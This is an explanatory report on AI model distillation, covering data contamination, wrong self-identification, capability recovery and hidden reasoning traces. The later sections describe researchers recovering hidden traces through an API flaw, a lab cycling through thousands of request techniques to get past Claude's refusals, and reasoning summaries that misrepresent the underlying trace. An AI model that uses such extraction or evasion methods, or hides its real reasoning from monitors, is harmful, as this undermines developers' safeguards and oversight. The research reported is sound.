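So a developer can reach that level without buying a teacher's text, at least with Microsoft's resources, which included 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for pretraining. Microsoft still used other companies' models to help choose the data. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored web pages about programming so that the team could discard the poor ones.

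### What web crawlers pick up

There is now so much model-written text on the web that it has become difficult to exclude. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026) used a detection program on English-language pages from Common Crawl. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or heavily edited them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, when hardly any AI text existed, which gives a rough idea of its false positive rate.

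Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a higher figure from the company Graphite, which looked only at articles and lists of at least 100 words. By its count, AI has written about half of those published since early 2025. Neither study identifies which model wrote the text.

In January 2025, the media reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training its reasoning model R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Later that year, *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. In its supplement, DeepSeek wrote that it had pretrained the underlying model, V3-Base, only on web pages and e-books and had added no synthetic data. It acknowledged that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly. It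 also denied intentionally adding such text in the last phase of pretraining, when other developers add generated text.

DeepSeek told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The company has not published its training data, so outsiders can't check this claim.

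The amount of model-written text that enters pretraining by accident could be large. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens and released V3 in December 2024. In the second half of 2024, Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged 4.7% of English .com pages. If only 2% of V3-Base's training text came from other models, that would be about 300 billion tokens, which is within the range of Lambert's estimate for the Claude exchanges. Each of those tokens would be much less useful than one from the Claude exchanges, because people post AI text for many reasons, often to fill a commercial website, while a distiller chooses prompts that test the skills it wants.

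Even so, some of the closed-model text may have helped with R1 by giving reinforcement learning more successful attempts to reward. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that this training can move a correct answer to first place if the base model already ranks it among its top fifteen or so. The article adds that V3-Base may have been good at guessing partly because its web data included other models' outputs.

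Microsoft AI tried to remove AI-generated text from the pretraining data for MAI-Thinking-1. It scored web pages with its own detector, inspected the results by hand to find websites with a lot of AI text, and dropped those sites entirely. This method doesn't remove AI text from sites where most of the writing is human, so some very likely remained in the data.

### What a wrong name can show

Users regularly catch models giving another model's name. This isn't proof of distillation, though many people take it as such. A student can copy the name from its teacher's text, as Lambert suggests, but a model can also learn the phrase "I am ChatGPT" from chat logs posted online. For a long time, nearly every example of an AI assistant on the web was ChatGPT, so a model with no better information about itself would call itself ChatGPT too.

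*Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a March 2026 test in which a researcher put 32 questions such as "What is your name?" to each of 102 models, in English and Chinese. More than a third gave another model's name at least once. DeepSeek's V3.2 Speciale did so in 77% of its answers and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in 39%. But Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, gave its name as ChatGPT on one prompt and as DeepSeek on another. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of distillation, and the DeepSeek answer is weak evidence that Anthropic copied DeepSeek.

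Suppose that 60% of models distilled from a competitor give a wrong name at least once, and 30% of other models do. A wrong name then doubles the odds that a model was distilled from a competitor, so someone who had put the chance at 25% should raise it to 40%. Both rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the sweep suggests that the rate for other models is well above zero.

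An observer learns even less when a model gives the right name, since its developer can easily remove the wrong one. The developer can replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the training text, or filter out mentions of other developers, as the Olmo team did. It can also correct the name after release. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found that Kimi K3, whose origins are in dispute, claimed to be Claude in four of ten runs on 17 July 2026 and in none of ten on 20 July.

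They also tested whether telling a model it is Claude makes it behave more like Claude. When they told this to GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, it used phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 42% of its answers, up from 12%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used them in 88%. But GLM also wrote "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, a phrase that Sonnet used in only 1%. It was imitating a stereotype of Claude, which it could have learned from Claude's answers or from other people's descriptions and parodies of them. Kimi K3's style hardly changed. The researchers concluded that a model's use of the name Claude is not proof of distillation.

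If a model wrongly calls itself Claude or ChatGPT, that is at most evidence that text in which an assistant uses that name got into its training data at some stage. It doesn't show whether the developer bought that text or crawled it, or how much the model learned from it. Records of who bought which answers, like the account data behind Anthropic's accusations, are much more direct evidence on those questions.

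## How much capability the student recovers

Even when a developer openly says it distilled a model, it is hard to tell how much the student gained. People measure the gain in at least three ways, and the same student can look like a near-copy of its teacher on one measure and a minor improvement on another.

### Score, compute and months

The simplest measure is the share of the teacher's benchmark score. If the teacher solves 70% of the problems on a test and the student solves 62%, the student has 89% of the teacher's score. But this ignores what the student could already do. If it solved 55% before distillation, it gained 7 of the 15 points that separated it from the teacher, or 47% of the gap:

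$$G=\frac{s_1-s_0}{t-s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the student's scores before and after distillation, and $t$ is the teacher's score. The two figures differ most when distillation barely works. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters averaged 15.6% on four mathematics contests. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers from its teacher, a larger Qwen model that averaged 56.5%, raised the student's average to 17.3%. The student reached 31% of the teacher's score, but distillation closed only 4% of the gap between them.

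The compute saving is the training compute a developer needs to reach a given score without a teacher model, divided by the compute it needs with one. It is hard to estimate because developers rarely train the same model both ways.

Governments mostly care about lag, the number of months the student is behind closed models. Suppose closed models first reached 50% on the test in January, 60% in April and 70% in July, and the student comes out in September. If it scores 62%, it is five months behind, because closed models reached 60% in April. If it would have scored 55% without distillation, it would have been eight months behind, so distillation removed three months of lag. *How far behind are open models?* uses this method, with thresholds five points apart on most benchmarks. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking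 gap is the time the side that is behind will need to reach today's frontier, and estimating it requires a forecast.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched ChatGPT. The developers of one, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that other people had already put online, including about 50,000 conversations from the sharing site ShareGPT.

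About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of academic knowledge, factual recall and programming, the students scored no better than before training, and sometimes worse. Training on more of ChatGPT's text didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

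The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before distillation and 81% after training on 150 million tokens, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. Asked to compare two reinforcement-learning algorithms, the best student wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely inaccurate. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge often missed such errors. As a judge, GPT-4 showed the same trends, though it favored ChatGPT slightly more than the crowd workers did.

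Training on one narrow task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark.

| Student | Before training | After general ChatGPT conversations | After 6,000 similar questions | ChatGPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

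The larger student closed 64% of its gap to ChatGPT with the narrow data and fell further behind with the general data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already knows. Training a student to copy answers to questions it can't answer itself teaches it to guess. They thought matching ChatGPT broadly would take a better base model or an enormous amount of imitation data. They acknowledged that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and had not used the teacher's judgments for reinforcement learning.

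### DeepSeek-R1's students

The best-known success came in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two of Meta's Llama models on 800,000 examples written by its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek used ordinary fine-tuning, with two or three passes over the data and no reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the examples total about 4 billion tokens, roughly 27 times the size of the largest dataset in the Berkeley experiments.

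| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
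| GPT-4o (for comparison) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

AIME is a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, MATH is a set of mostly easier contest problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The last two columns measure programming. The largest Qwen student had 91% of R1's score on AIME, 97% on MATH, and 87% on both GPQA and LiveCodeBench. The smallest had 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME.

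The MATH scores overstate how well distillation worked. DeepSeek's V3, which shares R1's base model but lacks its long reasoning, scored 90.2 on MATH, 93% of R1's score. It scored only 39.2 on AIME, so AIME is a much better test of whether a student has learned to reason like R1.

Even on AIME, the share of R1's score that the student recovers depends on how many attempts the models get. The 7-billion-parameter student solved 55.5% of the problems on a single attempt, which is 70% of R1's score. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, the student solved 25 of the 30 and R1 solved 26. The student could usually reach the right answer, but it did so less reliably than R1 on a single attempt.

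DeepSeek's table leaves out the students' scores before distillation, but DeepSeek also trained the base model of its 32-billion-parameter student by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. That version scored 47.0 on AIME, while the distilled version scored 72.6. Distillation therefore closed 78% of the gap between the reinforcement-learning version and R1 on AIME, 66% on LiveCodeBench, 47% on MATH and 43% on GPQA. A better reinforcement-learning run would reduce these percentages, though Qwen's own reasoning model of that size, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored only 50.0 on AIME.

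R1 was an unusually good teacher because students could learn from its complete reasoning traces. One training example asks for the only positive integer that makes a certain sum an integer. R1 simplifies the sum to the square root of $n^4+289$, notes that the result looks too simple, and rechecks its steps. It then factors 289, finds that $n$ is 12, and substitutes 12 back in to check that the root is 145. A student trained on this trace gets an example of each step, including the checks. A distiller who buys answers from a closed model would get the final answer and a tidy explanation, or at best a summary of the reasoning. Training on answers alone can make a student worse. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 68.4% to 31.4% on MATH after training on answers without the reasoning.

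DeepSeek also owned the teacher, so it could generate as much text as it wanted without anyone closing its accounts. On the other hand, it did not try to maximize the students' performance. It wrote that adding reinforcement learning could improve them substantially, and a rival building a product would add it.

### Why the 2023 result did not hold for reasoning

R1's students trained on text that included reflection and checking. The Berkeley students trained on ChatGPT's answers to whatever people asked it, and those answers mostly gave conclusions with short explanations. DeepSeek argues that even human-written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn. A habit such as substituting an answer back into the problem helps on thousands of problems, unlike a fact such as a film director's name, which answers only one question. Beren (2026), in *Distillation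 Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks people have oversold distillation, but still calls text from frontier models a "relatively sample efficient" way to get a model started on reasoning.

The base models were also much better. The two smallest Qwen students started from versions that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. Some base models could already do more than their scores suggested. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its pretraining data was unlikely to include reasoning traces. Without any teacher, it reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary chat version. This fits the Berkeley team's view that fine-tuning brings out ability the base model already has. The team seems to have underestimated how much mathematical ability base models had, and how little text it would take to bring it out.

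The Berkeley team also used different tests from DeepSeek, covering factual recall, academic knowledge and short programs. DeepSeek's results are mostly for contest mathematics and programming, where long reasoning helps. R1's students trained on many problems like those in the tests, so they are more like the Berkeley students trained on one type of factual question than those trained on general conversations. DeepSeek's results are good evidence that a student can acquire a teacher's reasoning skill, but weak evidence that it can acquire everything the teacher knows.

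Nobody has separated these causes by training a 2023 base model on 2025 data. *The Distillation Game* (2026) provides some evidence from a weak student, Llama-3.2-3B, trained on text from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the student rose from 0.8% to between 52% and 55%, depending on the teacher. On MATH it rose from 1.0% to only 12–16%. Because it started below 1% on school problems, some of the improvement probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form. R1's smallest student, with half as many parameters, reached 83.9% on MATH, but it started from a base specialised in mathematics and trained on complete traces. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but strong teachers clearly don't guarantee high scores on harder problems.

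### Larger students and the recoverability audit

R1's larger students did better than its smaller ones. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied one possible reason, that a larger student can follow more of the teacher's reasoning. A student was shown the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each of 1,000 correct solutions and tried four times from each point to finish the solution. The paper calls the share of correct finishes "prefix recovery".

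Given the first three-quarters of a correct solution, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters finished 71.0% of solutions correctly, compared with 85.5% for the model with 1.7 billion and 91.9% for the one with 4 billion. Li and colleagues tested these student models before any distillation, so the figures don't measure how much of a teacher's ability distillation recovers. Finishing a solution that is already three-quarters written is also much easier than starting one. The averages depend on the mix of problems too. Half the solutions were ones that the smallest student found hard, and it finished 48% of these correctly, compared with 85% for the 4-billion-parameter model. On the other half, the figures were 94% and 99%.

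The audit's distillation experiments suggest that students recover less capability. Each teacher was the next larger open Qwen3 model, and the students trained to match its probabilities for every token, which a closed API doesn't provide.

| Student (parameters) | Teacher | Contest mathematics, before → after | Short programs, before → after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 21.2 → 25.5 | 33.5 → 37.2 |
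| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 36.8 → 39.4 | 57.9 → 60.4 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 48.0 → 48.0 | 73.8 → 75.6 |
| 8 billion | 14 billion | 49.9 → 48.9 | 82.9 → 83.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that matching the teacher's probabilities helps small students most, because larger ones can already use most of the teacher's solutions. But the larger students also had less to gain. The 8-billion-parameter model that taught the 4-billion one was less than two points better at mathematics. In programming, the gains don't shrink with student size when measured as a share of the gap to the teacher. They are 15% for the smallest student, 15% for the next and 20% for the 4-billion-parameter one. These figures rest on few problems, though, since the programming test has only 164 and the 20% comes from three of them.

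The training was also light. The mathematics examples were school word problems, the programming set had 120 examples, and the researchers trained only small add-on modules for the two larger students because their hardware could not handle full training. So the audit is poor evidence about what a company could get by training on billions of tokens from a frontier teacher, but it supports the idea that a student needs enough ability of its own to use a teacher's reasoning.

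Distillation also adds little in other settings when the teacher is only slightly better than the student. *DistillGuard* distilled Qwen3-14B into a finished 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The student's score fell from 68.4% to 67.8% on MATH and from 94.5% to 91.5% on a programming test, while its rating on a chat benchmark rose from 8.04 to 8.20. This is a milder version of the 2023 pattern, in which conversation improved and problem-solving did not.

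### Which abilities transfer

Style transfers most easily. The Berkeley student models picked up ChatGPT's lists, its tone and its tendency to decline questionable requests, and their output became less toxic as they trained on more of its text. In the GPT-5-Chat experiments in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, student models trained by plain imitation shortened their answers to about the teacher's length. A developer can therefore cheaply copy how a model talks to users without necessarily getting the abilities behind the answers.

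Step-by-step mathematics also transfers well if the student is trained on the steps and starts from a capable base model. R1's 7-billion-parameter student solved six times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, which cost much more to train. On GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge, it scored 49.1 against GPT-4o's 49.9. Small students recover less of R1's programming ability. On LiveCodeBench, the 32-billion-parameter student reached 87% of R1's score, the 7-billion-parameter student 57% and the smallest 26%.

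A fairly large base model seems to matter for tests that rely on knowledge. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 65.2 on GPQA, three points more than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, but it scored slightly lower on AIME (70.0 against 72.6). GPQA questions have four choices, so guessing gets 25%. The smallest Qwen student scored 33.8, which is 47% of R1's score, or 19% after subtracting 25 points from both scores to account for guessing.

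Phi-4's weak recall and the Berkeley student models' falling scores on Natural Questions both suggest that obscure facts transfer worst. A distiller can still improve recall on a chosen subject by asking the closed model many questions about it.

The results for agents, which use tools over many steps, fall between these extremes. *ActionOPD* (2026) describes a method that transfers a teacher's choice of action without requiring the student to match its tokens. Qwen3 students with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved by 3.3 to 6.9 points on average across four benchmarks not used in training. The larger student had a higher final score, and the stronger teacher produced better students. These gains on unfamiliar tasks are real but much smaller than those in mathematics from R1's traces.

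These differences help explain why people disagree about finished models. The White House's April 2026 memo said that distilled models only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity ability of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. A student can surpass its teacher in some areas, as phi-4 did with GPT-4o, if its developer adds good data and training of its own, but its score then no longer shows how much of its ability came from the teacher.

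### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, published in April 2026, is the best-known attempt to estimate how much compute distillation saves. It considered whether companies with a tenth of the leading laboratories' compute could keep up. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The essay concluded that distillation could plausibly let such companies come close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. If distillation cut the compute they needed to a quarter, for example, a tenfold disadvantage would in effect shrink to two and a half times.

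Epoch AI used R1's students to estimate that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed severalfold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. It distrusted estimates that differed so much between benchmarks, so it looked for broader evidence. It cited Olmo 3's sixfold saving in tokens and OpenAI's "mini" models, which appear, judging by their speed, to have several times fewer parameters than their teachers. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

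Epoch AI called this evidence patchy. Olmo's advantage is measured in tokens and the mini models' in parameters, and neither converts easily into compute. Epoch AI's estimate also assumes that the student keeps about 95% of the teacher's performance over a wide range of tasks, which R1's students did only on MATH. Epoch AI acknowledged that capability gets harder to transfer as the student shrinks, and said it would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept its teacher's full range of abilities. It also warned that developers may tune distilled models to well-known benchmarks, that leading labs can withhold their strongest models, and that a student's developer probably still needs to do large-scale reinforcement learning.

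The saving also depends on how one counts parameters. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The 32-billion-parameter student uses all of its parameters for each token, so pretraining it on the same amount of text as R1 would have taken only about 14% less compute. The 7-billion-parameter student would have needed about a fifth of R1's compute, but it kept only 70% of R1's single-attempt score on AIME and 69% on GPQA. A fivefold saving at 95% of the score is therefore realistic for MATH, but not for the harder tests in DeepSeek's table.

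DeepSeek fine-tuned R1's students on text that R1 had generated. Epoch AI mistakenly described them as learning from R1's probabilities over tokens, so the results are more relevant to closed models, whose customers get only text, than Epoch AI supposed. The important remaining difference from closed models is that R1's reasoning is visible.

### How many months it removes

Nobody has a good estimate of how many months of lag distillation removes, but gains in benchmark scores can be converted into months. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on its combined index of benchmarks, or four months. At that rate of two points a month, a developer that gained four points from distillation would cut its lag by two months. If the frontier moved twice as fast, the same gain would cut the lag by only one month.

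How much capability the student appears to recover also depends on the test. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 performs about as well as the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, while a joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* argues that the gap is probably larger on real work than on benchmarks, because the big closed labs have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

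Even an accurate estimate of the lag does not show how long the lag would have been without distillation. Toner told senators that the public evidence does not show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Just Security, a website on national-security law, notes that outsiders have trouble measuring the benefit of any one campaign. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted against both distillation and evasion of chip export controls. It gives no separate figure for distillation, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping both.

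To measure how much lag distillation removes, a developer would have to train the same model with and without bought answers and publish both results. DeepSeek's comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning is the closest public example, but even there the difference in months is hard to measure. The distilled version scored 72.6 on AIME and the reinforcement learning version scored 47.0, both between GPT-4o's 9.3 and the 79.2 of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Measured against only those two closed models, both versions have the same lag, although the distilled version solved about 50% more problems.

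## Hidden reasoning traces

The models distilled from R1 learned mathematics from complete reasoning traces, which the leading closed models don't show. Anyone distilling Claude or GPT has to obtain their hidden traces, find a substitute, or train without them.

### What a trace adds to an answer

Suppose someone asks a model for the smallest positive whole number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, 3 when divided by 5, and 2 when divided by 7. A closed model might reply: "The number is 23, which is 3 × 7 + 2, 5 × 4 + 3 and 7 × 3 + 2." The reply is correct and easy to check, but it doesn't show how anyone would find 23. The trace behind it might read:

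> Remainder 2 for both 3 and 7, so it's 2 more than a multiple of 21. Candidates: 2, 23, 44. Try 2: dividing by 5 leaves 2, but I need 3. Try 23: leaves 3, good. Anything smaller? Only 2, which failed. So 23.

A student trained on the reply has to produce "23" before any working. If it gives that token a probability of 2%, the loss is 3.9, and training makes "23" more likely after this particular question. That doesn't help when the remainders change. A student trained on the trace reaches "23" after the test that confirms it, when it might give the token a probability of 95%, for a loss of 0.05. Most of the learning happens earlier, when the student learns to combine the conditions for 3 and 7, a step that works on many similar problems. The student also sees a candidate fail and what to do next.

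*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measured how much a teacher's reasoning helps a student learn to carry out tasks on websites. The reasoning passages in the teacher's recorded attempts averaged about 1,000 characters. The student completed 41.5% of the tasks in the WebArena benchmark after training on the full passages and 33.6% after training with the reasoning removed. Cutting each passage off at 500 characters gave 31.0%, and cutting at 250 gave 26.8%, both worse than no reasoning. The researchers suggest that the student learned to break off in the middle of a thought.

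They also tried a teacher with a larger budget for private thinking, and its student reached only 24.4%. They suspect that this teacher did more of its reasoning privately and wrote down a condensed version. Someone distilling a closed model has to work from roughly the same kind of condensed text.

A full trace isn't always the best teaching text, though. The student has to learn to predict every token of it, and *Beyond the Answer* (2026) notes that a student may struggle to learn from a detailed derivation in the form it's given. Its method edits the student's own attempts instead. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that hard problems with long, varied reasoning taught students the most, but that mixing in some examples with only the final answer made the student more efficient at inference. A distiller would still rather have the full trace, because they can then choose how much of it to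 use.

### How developers came to hide them

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the traces from the start and showed customers a summary, citing user experience, competitive advantage, and its wish to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of trouble. Monitoring works better if the developer does not train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and unpolished reasoning can contain things the developer doesn't want customers to read. For example, in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about which cars are easy to steal but to write only advice for manufacturers. The visible answer was harmless, but the hidden trace described the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

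Google and Anthropic at first showed their models' reasoning, Google with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December 2024 and Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Between those releases, DeepSeek released R1 with both its traces and its weights open. In May 2025, Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries, and some developers complained that they could no longer see where a prompt had gone wrong. The same month, Anthropic released Claude 4, which used a smaller model to condense longer traces.

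*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Claude, GPT and Gemini APIs all returned only summaries of their models' reasoning traces. Claude's summaries were the shortest and GPT-5 mini's the longest. The APIs also return an encrypted copy of the trace, which the customer's program sends back with the next request so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning.

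A summary can also misrepresent the trace. For a contest problem about a pentagon, Claude's summary described a steady derivation using the law of cosines. The trace that Panfilov and colleagues recovered began with a note that this was a known contest problem with the answer 60, followed by an attempt to work it out. They found many such mismatches, and some GPT-5 reasoning was so compressed that it was hard to read. A student model trained on the pentagon trace would learn to state an answer that it probably doesn't remember, so some hidden traces would be poor training data.

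### Whether distillers have obtained hidden traces

In this dispute, "reasoning" can refer to several kinds of text. In the remainder problem, the hidden trace includes the failed candidate, while a summary might read only "I combined the conditions for 3 and 7 and tested the results against 5." A customer can also ask a model to explain an answer it has already given, and it will write a new derivation. That derivation may be good training material, but the answer, 23, is already in the conversation when the model writes it, so it will probably lead directly to 23. Having such an explanation doesn't mean that anyone has read the hidden trace.

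In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of asking Claude to set out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot of attempting to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. It did not say whether Moonshot had succeeded. In the same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that sought Gemini's full reasoning, apparently to reproduce it in languages other than English. Google said its systems had recognised the campaign in real time and protected the traces.

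Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence that distillers had obtained full non-public reasoning chains. That was a fair reading of what companies had published by then. Whether distillers had obtained them matters legally because hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify as a trade secret than an answer any customer can buy.

Lambert took the opposite view in August, writing that distillers do get reasoning tokens out of the APIs in ways the providers don't intend, and that fine-tuning data would be very hard to train on without them. He argued that models trained without the reasoning would be less likely to call themselves Claude, but gave no direct evidence.

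Later in August, Panfilov and colleagues showed that customers could have read hidden traces. They found a flaw in how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled the encrypted copies, and used it to recover reasoning from all three companies' models. They had no originals to compare against, but on 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered text closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the APIs had reported. They estimated that recovering 10,000 traces would cost about $720, on top of the price of the original answers.

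The method stopped working after it was reported to the companies. But the cryptographer Matthew Green had disclosed the underlying weakness in May and, by his account, the companies did not acknowledge that it had security implications. Distillers therefore had at least several weeks to use it, and possibly much longer.

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of exploiting this kind of flaw to harvest Claude's hidden traces. It also described a laboratory that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the laboratory used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic says Alibaba instead made Claude write out its reasoning in its visible replies. This text comes before the answer and contains real working, but it may not match Claude's hidden trace.

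American security agencies made similar accusations that month in a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory accuses MiniMax of extracting reasoning data. It also describes prompts that ask a model to explain an answer it has already given, which yields an after-the-fact explanation rather than the hidden trace. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

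The finished models contain some evidence of distillation. For each of 30 difficult exam questions, Panfilov and colleagues started Kimi K3's reasoning with the first 1% of Opus 4.8's trace, then let Kimi write the rest and the answer. On 29 of the 30, Kimi's answer shared more short word sequences with Opus's answer than when Kimi reasoned unaided. On the science and mathematics questions, the average overlap rose from 0.16 to 0.31. For Inkling, another open model, it barely changed (0.21 to 0.22). There was also no significant shift when the researchers started Kimi with Inkling's reasoning, or Inkling with Kimi's.

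One would expect this if Kimi K3 had trained on Opus's reasoning together with its answers, but also if it had trained on reasoning that Claude wrote in visible replies. Panfilov and colleagues call the results "suggestive but inconclusive" because they tested few questions and had only approximate copies of the traces.

The most specific evidence against the Chinese developers is therefore Anthropic's account of its own logs. Outsiders can't inspect those logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But independent researchers showed that a method like the one Anthropic describes worked, so some developers probably obtained real traces. How many they obtained is much less certain. The closest thing to a count is Anthropic's claim that Zhipu passed 770,609 exchanges in ten days through a program that cleaned up extracted reasoning. If each exchange held a different trace, that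 would be about three-quarters of what Lambert considers a typical fine-tuning set.

### What concealment costs a distiller

Tests by Javaheri and colleagues in September 2026 suggest that closing the leak of hidden traces may harm a distiller much less than the web-agent experiment implies, because developers usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur. Suppose a student makes 64 attempts at a problem. If it succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of even one success is 0.6%, so there is almost never anything to reward. If imitation raises its success rate to one in 100, the chance is 47%. Teaching text therefore only has to make the student produce correct solutions occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then make them common.

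Javaheri and colleagues found this pattern in their students. Imitation greatly increased the share of problems a student could solve at least once in many tries, and reinforcement learning did more for its accuracy on a single try. Their main student was Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, in its base version. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already gone through reinforcement learning and whose full reasoning they could read. The scores are percentages on two sets of contest mathematics problems:

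| Llama student's training | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Imitation of full traces | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 23.6 | 19.4 |

They then hid the teacher's traces and trained a student on text derived only from summaries and final answers. Right after imitation, this student did worse than the one trained on full traces. After reinforcement learning, the two scored essentially the same on these two tests, although the student trained on summary-based text sometimes lost more of its ability on GSM8K's easier school problems.

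The researchers repeated the experiment with three closed teachers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries that the APIs return to any customer. They also obtained Claude's and GPT's hidden traces through a variant of the flaw that Panfilov and colleagues had found, but could not get Gemini's because Google had already fixed the flaw. For Claude and GPT, students trained on summaries again performed about as well as those trained on full traces.

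These students were very weak, however. Imitating full traces before reinforcement learning added 6.3 points on Minerva Math and 4.6 on MATH500, but the student still failed more than three-quarters of the problems. A student at that level may not be able to use the finer points of a trace, so a rougher version might work just as well. A trillion-parameter student that already solves most contest problems might need the details that a summary leaves out. Javaheri and colleagues lacked the computing power to run reinforcement learning on models above 3 billion parameters, and they chose not to target the companies' most capable models. They also tested only mathematics. They expect summaries to be enough for agents too, because an agent produces many visible intermediate steps, but they have not shown it.

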